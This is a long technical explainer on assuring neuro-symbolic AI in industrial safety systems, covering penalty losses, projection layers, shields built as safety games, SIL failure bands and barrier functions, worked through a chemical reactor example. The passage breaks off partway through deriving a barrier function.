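# Reliability of neuro-symbolic AI in safety-critical industrial systems: what formal constraints can and cannot assure

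## What a neuro-symbolic industrial system is, and what it means to assure one

A neuro-symbolic system combines a learned model with explicit rules or logic that people can read and machines can check. In industry, the learned model may be a controller that sets a valve, a classifier that detects people in camera images, or a language model that writes code for production machinery. The rules limit what the whole system may do. For example, it must not exceed a certain temperature, or it may command a certain speed only while a guard is shut. Assuring such a system means giving others reasons they can inspect for believing that it will stay within those limits where it is used.

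### Learned components and formal rules

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is usually a neural network, a long calculation containing thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs examples through the calculation, measures the error of the results with a formula called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. No engineer writes down how the component should treat a particular input, and an input unlike anything in the training data still produces an output. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a national edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, concludes that it is difficult to explain why a learned function behaves as it does or to guarantee its performance.

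A formal constraint, or rule, is a logical or mathematical requirement precise enough for a machine to check. Rules and neural networks have roughly opposite weaknesses. According to *On Neuro-Symbolic AI for Abnormal Event Detection in Process Safety* (Amblard, Russo and Sin, 2025), neural networks cope with large amounts of noisy data but are opaque, while logic-based systems follow constraints rigorously and need far less data, but scale badly and cannot handle data in an unexpected format.

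Manufacturers combine neural models with symbolic rules for several reasons besides safety. In a weld-inspection project reported in Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, neural models learn to spot cracks and pores in images of welds. A linked set of welding rules then traces a pore to a likely cause, such as an electrode that travelled too fast, and a person decides whether to change the setting. These rules help explain the defect but do not guarantee that the weld is sound. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), a review of methods for forecasting machine faults, adds that explicit rules let engineers check a model's output against physical laws. Other products combine the two simply because of how industrial software is built. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026)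 points out that mature industrial software seldom consists of a single network. Hand-written code surrounds the learned parts and enforces the logical requirements, so many products are neuro-symbolic even if nobody has called them that. The same paper rates assurance as the hardest aspect of these products.

### One rule in three notations

Take a robot cell with this rule: whenever a person is in the zone, the arm stops within 0.5 s.

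Propositional logic, the simplest formal language, builds statements from symbols that are either true or false. Let $P$ stand for "a person is in the zone" and $S$ for "the arm is at rest". The nearest propositional version is

$$P \rightarrow S$$

which reads "$P$ implies $S$". The formula is false in exactly one case, when $P$ is true and $S$ is false. With nobody in the zone, a moving arm and a resting arm both satisfy it. But the half second has vanished. Applied to every instant, the formula requires the arm to be at rest at the very moment the person crosses the line, which no machine with mass can manage.

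Temporal logic adds operators for time, and signal temporal logic attaches time ranges to them:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(P \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,0.5]}\, S)$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\mathbf{F}_{[0,0.5]}$ means "at some moment within the next 0.5 s". The formula doesn't require the arm to stay at rest, so an arm that paused for an instant every 0.4 s and moved in between would satisfy it even with a person standing in the zone the whole time. Another version, $\mathbf{G}\,(\mathbf{H}_{[0,0.5]}\,P \rightarrow S)$, requires the arm to be at rest whenever $P$ has held throughout the last half second. This keeps the arm still while the person stays, but lets it keep moving if someone crosses the zone in 0.3 s. The English sentence doesn't specify which version is meant, so an engineer who knows the cell has to choose.

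In every version, $P$ is only a symbol, and a light curtain (a row of light beams that a body interrupts) or a camera classifier has to supply its value. Symbol grounding, the link between a symbol and the physical fact it stands for, is outside the logic.

### Where a rule can sit

Engineers can put a rule in the training loss, in the last layer of the network, between the model and the actuator (the valve or motor that acts on the plant), or in a checker for what the model writes at design time. This choice largely determines whether the constraint is soft or hard. A soft constraint is a rule that training penalizes the model for violating, but that the model can still violate afterwards. A hard constraint is a rule that the system's construction makes impossible to violate, given stated assumptions.

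A developer can put a rule into the loss by adding a term that grows with the size of the violation. The total loss is then the prediction error plus $\lambda$ times the violation, where $\lambda$ sets how heavily violations count. Amblard and colleagues describe an example by Capogrosso's group for detecting anomalies in factory equipment. A generative network learns to reconstruct normal sensor signals, and a signal it cannot reconstruct counts as an anomaly. During training, outputs that break a set of logical rules raise the loss. After training, the penalty no longer applies and only the learned weights remain. A larger $\lambda$ may make violations rarer, but as *HardNet++* (2026) notes, such penalties do not guarantee that the network obeys the rule when deployed.

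A rule in the last layer works on the output itself. The network produces a raw output $\hat{y}$, and a final step moves it to the nearest point that satisfies the rule. For linear rules of the form $Ax + By = b$, with inputs $x$ and outputs $y$, this step (a projection) is one line of algebra:

$$y = \hat{y} - B^{\top}(BB^{\top})^{-1}(Ax + B\hat{y} - b)$$

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (2024) adds a projection layer to a surrogate model (a fast learned stand-in for a slower simulation) of a plant that makes dimethyl ether and diethyl ether. The layer adjusts the predictions to satisfy the mass balance, in which the methanol, ethanol and water flowing in, minus a purge stream, must equal the sum of the three product streams. If the predicted product flows total 3 kg/h too much, the layer subtracts 1 kg/h from each. In the paper's tests, the remaining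 imbalance stayed around $10^{-7}$. A balanced prediction can still be wrong, since three incorrect flows can add up to the correct total. But projection doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) reports a lower error for a projected network than for an unconstrained one on a distillation process with nine outputs. Nonlinear rules generally can't be enforced with a single simple formula, so *HardNet++* repeats a correction step instead, which reaches any chosen tolerance under certain regularity conditions.

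The usual safeguard between the model and the actuator is a shield, which checks each proposed action and replaces any that would take the system out of the safe set. The safe set is a set of states from which some permitted sequence of actions keeps the system within its limits indefinitely. If the shield works, the system stays within those limits whatever the learned component proposes. A shield often needs a model of the plant's dynamics, a safe set computed in advance or an outside supervisor, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), and a careless design can make the whole system too restrictive to be useful. A variant in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) pairs a runtime monitor, which watches the system for violations, with a simple verified backup controller that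 takes over when the monitor rejects the learned controller.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes speed and separation monitoring, in which a robot stops before a person can reach it. Factories usually surround the robot's workspace with a light curtain. If a person moves at 1.6 m/s at most and the arm needs 0.5 s to stop, the curtain must stand at least 0.8 m from anything the arm can touch. If the system instead measures the person's position continuously and calculates everywhere the person and the arm could get to, the robot can keep working with someone about 0.2 m away.

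A check in this position needs the current state of the machine. For example, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable while the light curtain is clear and dangerous while something interrupts it. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested four language models on 15 typed commands to industrial controllers, each paired with two machine states that had opposite right answers. Without the state values, no model could reliably tell the two cases apart, even with the rules in the prompt. With them, the models judged between 0 and 13 of the 15 pairs correctly. An ordinary program that applied the rules got all 15, though the same rules had defined the right answers. The test is small and mostly of the researchers' own making, but the finding about missing information follows from logic, since identical inputs cannot reliably produce opposite answers.

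At design time, a language model writes a program for a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged computer that runs much factory machinery, and a separate tool checks the program against the rule before any machine runs it. In *SemaPLC* (2026), a candidate program must compile and pass runtime checks, and if it still fails after the allowed repairs, the tool reports the task as incomplete. Formal checkers use mathematical analysis to cover a program's possible behaviours, whereas a test covers one run at a time. These checkers are older than AI-written code, and *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) presents itself as a successor to an earlier one, PLCverif.

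A checker verifies only the properties it is given. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran AI-written programs against a simulated plant and found one that had passed every check but could not hand over a workpiece. The program required confirmation of receipt before releasing the workpiece, but the plant's receiver could confirm only after the release. An AI workflow had generated both the program and the properties, and both contained the same mistake.

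### The reactor, and the vocabulary of safety

The running example is a chemical reactor that must stay at or below 150 °C. The reaction gives off heat, which a coolant carries away, and a learned controller sets the cooling valve. In temporal logic, the requirement is $\mathbf{G}\,(T \le 150)$, where $T$ is the temperature in degrees Celsius. The plant is invented, but it resembles the simulated polymerisation reactor in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), where a learned controller adjusts the coolant temperature and the feed. Training subtracts 1,000 points from that controller's reward when the temperature crosses a threshold that represents thermal runaway. The paper calls this a hard penalty, but in the terms used above it is a soft constraint, because a large penalty in training does not make the event impossible.

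Safety engineers describe such a plant in standard terms, most of them defined in IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, and repeated in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. The reactor's main hazard is a runaway, in which heat speeds up the reaction and the faster reaction gives off more heat. The equipment under control is the reactor; the standard treats the control system, and therefore the learned controller, as separate from it. A safety function brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazard. A safe state is a condition in which the risk from that hazard is tolerable, which for the reactor could mean the feed shut off, the cooling fully open and the temperature well under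 150 °C. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes ordinary control, which keeps a process within its normal operating limits, from trips and interlocks. When the process passes a set point, a trip returns it to a safe state. An interlock blocks an action that might start a hazard. The learned controller does ordinary control. A trip that opens emergency cooling at, say, 140 °C performs a safety function, and it depends on the water and power supplies as much as on its own electronics.

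HSE does not allow a claimed failure rate below $10^{-5}$ per hour, or about one failure in eleven years, for a control system outside the safety-related category. If an operator relies on the learned controller for a lower rate, the controller becomes a safety-related system.

### How rarely a safety function may fail

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), which sets how often the function may fail and how rigorously its makers must develop it. *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), from the certification company Intertek, gives the failure band for each level, and the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the matching risk-reduction factors. Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one.

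| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | Risk-reduction factor (low demand) | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 10,000 to 100,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 to 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | 100 to 1,000 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
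| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | 10 to 100 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |

A demand is an occasion when the function has to act. In low-demand mode, demands occur no more than once a year, and the measure is the chance that the function fails on demand. Intertek gives the example of a household smoke alarm, whose sensor works all the time even though a fire may never occur. In high-demand mode, demands occur more than once a year. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. High-demand and continuous modes both use the hourly column.

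Suppose the reactor would overheat once in ten years without its trip, and the trip fails on 0.5% of demands, which puts it in the SIL 2 band. Dangerous overheating then happens about once in 2,000 years. This calculation no longer holds if the learned controller drives the reactor to the trip point every month, because the trip is then in high-demand mode and has to meet a target for dangerous failures per hour. The same applies to a shield that overrides the controller several times a day.

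The figures are also less certain than they look. The 61508 Association works through an example of a high-pressure protection system with three pressure sensors and two shut-off valves. The first calculation gives a risk-reduction factor of 777. With a larger allowance for faults that strike several sensors at once, and with periodic tests that miss some faults, the factor for the same hardware drops to 295, which is still in SIL 2.

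That arithmetic covers only random hardware failures. An error in a trained network is usually a systematic failure, meaning that it has a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design or the process behind it. IEC 61508 relies on disciplined development from a specification to control systematic failures, but a learned function takes its behaviour largely from data. ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses this by grading AI elements by technology class (how far known safety methods can establish their required properties) and usage level (how directly they affect a safety function). The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the next.

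### The form of a guarantee

Every guarantee about these systems has the form "if these assumptions hold, this property holds". Software engineers call the written version an assume–guarantee contract. Zheng and colleagues want one at each boundary between learned and symbolic parts, with explicit assumptions about sensor quality, delays and operating conditions, but they caution that writing a contract down does not make it a formal guarantee. A contract for the reactor might be that if the thermometer is never wrong by more than 1 °C, the valve opens fully within 2 s of a command, and the reaction never gives off more heat than the design figure, then the temperature never exceeds 150 °C. A calculation with a model of the heat flows can establish that the temperature limit follows from these assumptions, but not that the thermometer is that accurate.

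Mathematical proof and computer-checked verification provide evidence about that step. Controlled experiments, statistical tests, and service and accident records provide evidence about whether the assumptions hold and how often the whole system fails. Standards and law specify what an operator has to demonstrate, and a complete safety case has to combine the evidence into a single argument about a particular plant.

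## What can be proved about a learned component held to formal rules

Most proofs about neuro-symbolic systems do not depend on what the network has learned. They concern the fixed mathematics that engineers put around it: a term in the loss, a correction of the output, a filter on the actions, or a second controller that can take over. If that mathematics alone determines whether the rule holds, the guarantee covers every possible set of weights, including badly trained ones. A penalty in the loss gives no such guarantee, because whether the rule holds still depends on the weights.

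### Penalties in the loss

Logic makes a rule either true or false, but training works by small adjustments and needs a quantity that changes gradually with the weights. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, obtain one from probability. Suppose the network outputs a probability $p_i$ for each of $n$ true-or-false statements. The semantic loss of a rule $\alpha$ is, up to a constant factor,

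$$L(\alpha, p) = -\log \sum_{x \,\models\, \alpha} \;\prod_{i:\,x_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\,x_i = 0} (1 - p_i)$$

The sum covers every assignment $x$ of true (1) or false (0) to the statements that satisfies the rule. Each product is the probability of one such assignment if the statements are independent, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds.

The propositional rule for the robot cell, $P \rightarrow S$, requires the arm to be at rest ($S$) if a person is in the zone ($P$). Suppose the network gives $P$ a probability of 0.9 and $S$ a probability of 0.8. The rule fails only if a person is present and the arm is moving, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.82, and the loss is $-\ln 0.82$, about 0.20. Raising the probability of $S$ to 0.99 cuts the loss to 0.009. Lowering the probability of $P$ to 0.01 instead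 cuts it to 0.002, but does not make the arm any more likely to stop.

Xu and colleagues prove that this is the only loss, up to a constant factor, that satisfies a short list of axioms. One axiom is that a stricter rule never has a lower loss, so two logically equivalent rules always have the same loss, however an engineer writes them.

Losses based on fuzzy logic lack this property. Fuzzy logic gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces the logical connectives with arithmetic. In the version named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, "A and B" has degree $\max(0,\, a+b-1)$, and "A implies B" has degree $\min(1,\, 1-a+b)$. If "the arm is at rest" has degree 0.8, then "the arm is at rest and the arm is at rest" has degree 0.6, though the two mean the same thing. Xu and colleagues encountered this dependence on wording when they tried to build a fuzzy-logic baseline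 for their experiments. The implication also has degree 1 whenever $b$ is at least as large as $a$. With $P$ and $S$ both at 0.8, the fuzzy penalty is zero, but the rule still fails with probability 0.16 if those values are read as probabilities. The drawback of semantic loss is computation, since $n$ statements have $2^n$ assignments. For simple rules, such as "exactly one of these is true", automated reasoning reduces the work to about $n$ steps.

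Whichever penalty a developer chooses, it enters the total loss with a weight $\lambda$, and the rest of the loss pulls against it. Suppose the reactor makes more product when it runs hot, so that the loss falls by one point per degree, and the penalty is the square of any excess over 150 °C:

$$-T + \lambda \max(0,\, T - 150)^2$$

The minimum is at $T = 150 + 1/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 10$, perfect training settles at 150.05 °C, and a larger $\lambda$ reduces the excess but never removes it. If the penalty is proportional to the excess rather than its square, the minimum is at exactly 150 °C when $\lambda$ is above 1. When $\lambda$ is below 1 there is no minimum, because each further degree lowers the rest of the loss by more than it adds in penalty. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) argues against soft constraints partly because some linear problems have no solution once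 the constraints become penalties.

Now suppose that the penalty on the training data is exactly zero. The rule is that at 147 °C or above the valve must be at least a quarter open, and the training data contain only whole-number temperatures. Write $r(z) = \max(0, z)$, a standard building block of neural networks, and consider this very small network:

$$u(T) = 0.5 - 2\,\big[\,r(T-147.25) - 2\,r(T-147.5) + r(T-147.75)\,\big]$$

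At every whole-number temperature the bracket is zero and the valve is half open, so the penalty is zero on all the training data. At 147.5 °C the bracket is 0.25 and the valve is shut. The same construction works for any finite set of training inputs and any new input outside it, so a component with zero penalty on its training data can still violate the rule at any other input. Ordinary training seldom produces such a spike, but how seldom has to be measured. If new inputs come from the same source as a fresh test sample, statistical methods can put an upper bound on how often violations occur, but can't rule them out.

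Min and Azizan (2024) add in *HardNet*, the predecessor of *HardNet++*, that the trouble can also arise with ordinary inputs. A classic theorem shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired on a bounded range of inputs. But a plant's best operating point is often at a limit. If the ideal output is exactly 150, the upper limit, a network accurate to within 0.1 may output 150.1.

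### Output layers that correct the prediction

For a permitted region $C(x)$, which may depend on the input $x$, the projection of a raw output $\hat{y}$ is

$$y = \arg\min_{z \,\in\, C(x)} \lVert z - \hat{y} \rVert$$

If the region is not empty and includes its own boundary, it contains a point nearest to $\hat{y}$. Since $y$ is such a point, it obeys the rule. This proof does not depend on the weights, the training data or whether the input resembles that data. If the region is also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, there is only one nearest point, and moving $\hat{y}$ moves $y$ by no more than the same distance.

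What distinguishes one construction from another is mostly how it computes the correction. The projection formula for the chemical plant handled linear equations such as a mass balance. Min and Azizan handle lower and upper limits on linear combinations of the outputs, $b^l \le Ay \le b^u$, with

$$y = \hat{y} + A^{+}\big[\,r(b^l - A\hat{y}) - r(A\hat{y} - b^u)\,\big], \qquad A^{+} = A^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}$$

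Multiplying both sides by $A$ shows why this works. Since $AA^{+}$ is the identity, $Ay$ equals $A\hat{y}$ plus the bracket. The bracket raises any entry of $A\hat{y}$ that is below its lower limit to that limit, and reduces any entry above its upper limit to that limit. If the only rule is that the first output must be at least as large as the second, a raw output of (3, 5) becomes (4, 4). With several limits, the result always satisfies them but is not always the nearest point that does. The formula needs the rows of $A$ to be linearly independent, so it can limit at most as many quantities as the network has outputs.

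*CAffNet* (2026) also covers linear limits, but it projects the raw output onto the boundaries that different subsets of the limits define, discards the results that break any limit, and keeps the nearest of the rest. Its guarantee assumes that the permitted region is never empty. *SOC-Net* (2026) extends exact satisfaction to second-order cone constraints, which include some curved limits, such as a cap on a robot's speed in the plane, $\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2} \le v_{\max}$.

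For many convex regions, no single formula gives the projection, so the layer must repeat a simpler step. Grontas and colleagues split the region into a set of linear equations and a simpler set, such as a box of upper and lower bounds, and alternate between the two. They prove that the result converges to the true projection, provided that some point satisfies the constraints with some margin. In practice, the computer stops after a finite number of rounds, when the equations hold but the inequalities may hold only approximately. A designer who can bound the remaining error can subtract that bound from the limit, for example by enforcing 149.9 °C to guarantee 150 °C.

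*HardNet++* has the same sort of guarantee. Its theorem shows that each correction multiplies $V$, half the sum of the squared violations, by at most a fixed factor below 1. The error therefore shrinks exponentially but need not reach zero. In the paper's path-planning test, which used 500 corrections per output, the largest remaining error in the equations of motion was 0.058. The theorem assumes that the constraints are smooth, that a permitted point exists, and that the correction never reaches a point where a violation remains but its slope is zero.

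A language model that writes control code needs another kind of layer, because it chooses each token (a word or a fragment of one) from a finite list. Chiatti and colleagues describe layers that give zero probability to any output that would break a constraint, such as the grammar of a programming language. With that constraint, the model cannot write an ungrammatical program, though it can still write one that opens the wrong valve.

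Guaranteed obedience would be worth little if it made the network useless. A network that always outputs the same permitted number obeys the rule too. *SOC-Net* shows that its correction $\mathcal{P}$ avoids this problem, using two facts. The correction leaves a function $g$ unchanged if $g$ already obeys the rule, and it stretches distances by at most some factor $\kappa$. So for any raw network $f$,

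$$\lVert \mathcal{P}(f) - g \rVert = \lVert \mathcal{P}(f) - \mathcal{P}(g) \rVert \le \kappa\, \lVert f - g \rVert$$

If $\kappa$ is 2 and the raw network is within 0.01 of the ideal permitted function, the corrected network is within 0.02. *HardNet* and *CAffNet* prove similar theorems. These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

### Permitted regions with gaps

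Many industrial rules contain an "or". Suppose a pump may run at 0 to 3 or 7 to 10 units of speed, because its pipework resonates in between. This region is not convex, since 3 and 7 are both permitted but their average is not. A nearest permitted speed still exists, so a projection can still guarantee the rule. However, *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) notes that the nearest point in a non-convex set need not be unique. Here, a raw speed of 5 is equally far from 3 and 7, while 4.99 becomes 3 and 5.01 becomes 7. A tiny change in a sensor reading can therefore change the command by 4 units. If the motor has to pass through the forbidden band to follow that command, a rule about commands does not keep the pump out of the band.

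Iterative corrections can also get stuck. For example, the rule $y^2 \ge 1$ forbids values between −1 and 1. If the output starts at $\hat{y} = 0$, the slope of $y^2$ is zero, so the correction step in *HardNet++* is also zero and the output stays at 0, which violates the rule. The conditions of the *HardNet++* theorem exclude this case, so someone has to check them for each rule.

For linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not", two recent constructions give exact guarantees. In *Beyond the convexity assumption*, Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) correct the outputs one at a time in a chosen order. In their running example, the last of five outputs, $x_5$, must be at least $x_1$ and at most $x_4$, and if it exceeds $x_2$ it must also be at least $x_3$. If the first four outputs are 2, 4, 7 and 9, $x_5$ can be from 2 to 4 or from 7 to 9, so the method changes a raw value of 5 to 4.

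An early choice could leave no permitted value for a later output. For example, if $x_4$ were 1 and $x_1$ were 2, no value of $x_5$ would be permitted. Before training, the method therefore eliminates the variables in reverse order to derive the rules that the earlier ones must obey. Here, these rules are $x_1 \le x_4$ and either $x_1 \le x_2$ or $x_3 \le x_4$. Any earlier values that satisfy them leave at least one permitted value for the last variable. The number of derived rules can grow very quickly, and *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) notes that a different order of variables produces a different layer.

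*DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) adjusts all the outputs together. It lists every consistent combination of the alternatives in the rules, which divides the permitted region into convex pieces. It then adds a coordinate, $\eta$, for the distance that the output has to move, and fills in the gaps between the pieces to form a single convex set. Without $\eta$, the filled-in set in the pump example would be everything from 0 to 10, and projecting onto it would leave a raw speed of 4.5 unchanged. With $\eta$, the lowest point of the first piece for that raw speed is a speed of 3 at distance 1.5, and the lowest point of the second is a speed of 7 at distance 2.5. Minimising $\eta$ over the filled-in set gives 3, which is permitted.

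The theorem holds only if the solver returns an extreme point, meaning a corner of the filled-in set. If the raw speed is 5, the lowest point of each piece is at distance 2, and so is every point on the line between those two points, including the one at the forbidden speed of 5. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, returns a corner and so gives 3 or 7. A solver that stops in the middle of the line gives 5, which breaks the rule even though it solves the optimisation correctly.

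The number of combinations can also grow exponentially with the number of rules. Seven rules with two alternatives each have up to 128 combinations. In Pal and Li's simulated cooling plant, the layer took about 29 milliseconds per prediction, compared with less than a microsecond for the network alone. When two active rules contradict each other, no output can satisfy both. In their blood cell classification experiment, the layer then leaves the network's output uncorrected. That is reasonable for a classifier, but a controller would need another response, such as moving to a safe state.

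### Why a limit on the present temperature fails

The guarantees so far concern a single output. In the reactor, the network outputs a valve opening, but the rule applies to a temperature that responds to that opening over several steps. A projection layer can keep the opening between 0 and 1, but it cannot directly constrain the tank's temperature. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes limiting the output as a function of the input as usually unsuitable for systems with dynamics, because the danger depends on the state of the plant, which does not respond instantly.

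Some numbers make this concrete. In each step the reaction raises the temperature by 3 °C, and the coolant lowers it by 5 °C times the new valve opening $u$. The opening can change by at most 0.25 per step:

$$T_{k+1} = T_k + 3 - 5u_{k+1}, \qquad |u_{k+1} - u_k| \le 0.25, \qquad 0 \le u_{k+1} \le 1$$

Suppose the reactor is at 149 °C with the valve closed. This state satisfies a rule that checks only whether the current temperature is at most 150 °C, but a violation is already unavoidable. Even if the valve starts opening immediately at full speed, the temperature rises to 150.75 °C and then 151.25 °C over the next two steps. It falls to 150.5 °C in the third step and drops below the limit only in the fourth, at 148.5 °C.

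If the valve starts closed and opens at full speed, the temperature still rises by 1.75 °C in the first step and 0.5 °C in the second before falling. The total rise is 2.25 °C, so the true limit for a reactor with a closed valve is 147.75 °C.

### Building a shield as a safety game

For a plant this simple, following a single path is enough to find the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for learned controllers that finds the limit automatically for any finite plant model. The method treats control as a two-player game. In each round, the plant makes a move that the model allows, and the controller then chooses an action. The controller wins if no forbidden state ever occurs.

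A state of the reactor consists of the temperature and the present valve opening. Let the valve have five positions a quarter apart. The temperature then changes by +3, +1.75, +0.5, −0.75 or −2 °C per step, all multiples of 0.25, so the model needs only temperatures a quarter of a degree apart. If it also groups everything below, say, 100 °C into one state per valve position, the list of states is finite. The calculation goes as follows:

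1. Keep every state with a temperature of at most 150 °C.
2. Remove each state from which no valve movement is certain to lead to a state still on the list.
3. Repeat the second step until it removes nothing.

The procedure must stop because the list is finite and every pass except the last removes at least one entry. The table shows the highest temperature left on the list for each valve position.

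| Valve opening now | At the start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 148.25 | 147.75 | 147.75 |
| 0.25 | 150 | 149.5 | 149.5 | 149.5 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.75 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

The first pass checks one step ahead. With the valve closed, even the best move, opening it by a quarter, lets the temperature rise by 1.75 °C, so this pass removes every closed-valve state above 148.25 °C. From 148 °C with the valve closed, the reactor can reach 149.75 °C with the valve a quarter open, but the first pass removed that state, so the second pass removes the closed-valve state at 148 °C too. The third pass removes nothing, and the remaining states are the safe set.

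With this set, the shield responds as follows to a learned controller that keeps proposing to leave the valve where it is.

| State: temperature, valve | Proposed opening | Where it would lead | Shield | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 °C, 0 | 0 | 147 °C, 0 | accepts | 147 °C, 0 |
| 147 °C, 0 | 0 | 150 °C, 0 | replaces with 0.25 | 148.75 °C, 0.25 |
| 148.75 °C, 0.25 | 0.25 | 150.5 °C, 0.25 | replaces with 0.5 | 149.25 °C, 0.5 |
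| 149.25 °C, 0.5 | 0.5 | 149.75 °C, 0.5 | accepts | 149.75 °C, 0.5 |

In the second row, the proposal would not break the limit in that step, since 150 °C is allowed. The shield blocks it because, with the valve closed at 150 °C, nothing could prevent a violation in the next step.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such shields are correct and interfere minimally. Every state in the safe set has at least one action that stays in the set, because the procedure removes any state without one, so the shield always has a safe action to allow. If the plant starts in the set and the shield passes only actions that stay there, the plant never leaves. Interference is minimal because the procedure removes a state only if the plant, behaving as the model allows, could force a violation from there. The shield therefore never blocks an action that it could safely have let through.

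Both proofs assume that the model includes everything the real plant can do. The model can be coarse as long as it is conservative. If the heat of reaction could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5 °C per step, the game would have to use 3.5, and the limit for a closed valve would fall to 146.75 °C. If the plant does something outside the model, the construction counts the game as won from then on, and the guarantee no longer holds.

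Alshiekh and colleagues work through the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The inflow is up to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their game has 602 states, and the resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. From 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. The method derived the 93-litre limit, which was not in the specification, much as it derived 147.75 °C for the reactor.

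A shield can also act before the controller by giving it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield that acts afterwards has the advantage of working with a controller that is already trained. But it has to remain in place, because a controller trained behind it may never learn to avoid unsafe proposals if the shield has always replaced them. The main limitation is the size of the game. Every additional variable multiplies the number of states, and ten variables with 100 levels each have $10^{20}$ combinations, far too many to list.

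### Shields that allow a small risk

The game rules out any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. If every available action carries some small chance of a violation, no state counts as safe and no shield exists. Safety integrity levels, however, are defined by probabilities, so a natural alternative is a shield that keeps the probability of a violation below a stated limit.

A common compromise, the δ-shield, blocks an action only if it makes the risk much worse than the safest available action would. This does not limit the total risk, because small risks accumulate. For example, 100 steps with a 0.1% chance of failure each give about a 9.5% chance of failure overall. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that δ-shields do not guarantee any level of safety. It also proves that no shield can both always keep the risk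 below a chosen level and never interfere with a controller that is already safe enough.

In their counterexample, chance sends a plant to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a harmless action and one that certainly causes failure, and the permitted overall risk of failure is 0.5. A controller that takes the dangerous action in only one of the states fails half the time, which is within the limit. There are two such controllers, one for each state. To permit both controllers, the shield has to allow the dangerous action in both states, but it then also permits a third controller that takes the dangerous action in both and fails every time. The shield observes only the state that the plant reached, not what the controller would have done in the other one.

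Designers must therefore choose which guarantee to weaken. Heck and colleagues define one shield that assumes the worst about the branches it does not observe, and in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. Another assumes the best and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, so its safety guarantee is limited. Their most useful compromise starts from a record of situations and actions and adds permissions one by one while the total risk stays within the limit. In the counterexample, it might permit the dangerous action in the first state and then have to block it permanently in the second. This shield is safe within the model, but the actions it permits depend on the record engineers used to build it.

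### Barrier functions

A barrier function avoids listing the states. It is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. In continuous time, the controller has to satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

with some constant $\alpha > 0$. Far from the boundary $h$ is large, so the inequality lets it fall quickly. At the boundary $h$ is zero and may not fall at all. If the inequality always holds, then $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, and a system that starts inside the set never leaves it. For a controller that acts in steps, the corresponding inequality is

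$$h(\text{next}) \ge (1-\gamma)\, h(\text{now}), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

After $k$ steps, $h$ is at least $(1-\gamma)^k$ times its starting value and therefore not negative. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the safety margin may shrink by at most half in one step.

The proof takes one line once someone has found a suitable $h$. The obvious candidate for the reactor, $h = 150 - T$, doesn't work. At 149 °C with the valve closed, $h$ is 1, and even the best permitted action takes it to −0.75. A valid barrier function needs at least one available action that satisfies the inequality from every state in the safe set. One that works subtracts the rise still to come if the valve opens at full speed:

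$$h(T,u) = 150 - T - m(u), \qquad m(u) = \max(0,\,1.75 - 5u) + \max(0,\,0.5 - 5u)$$

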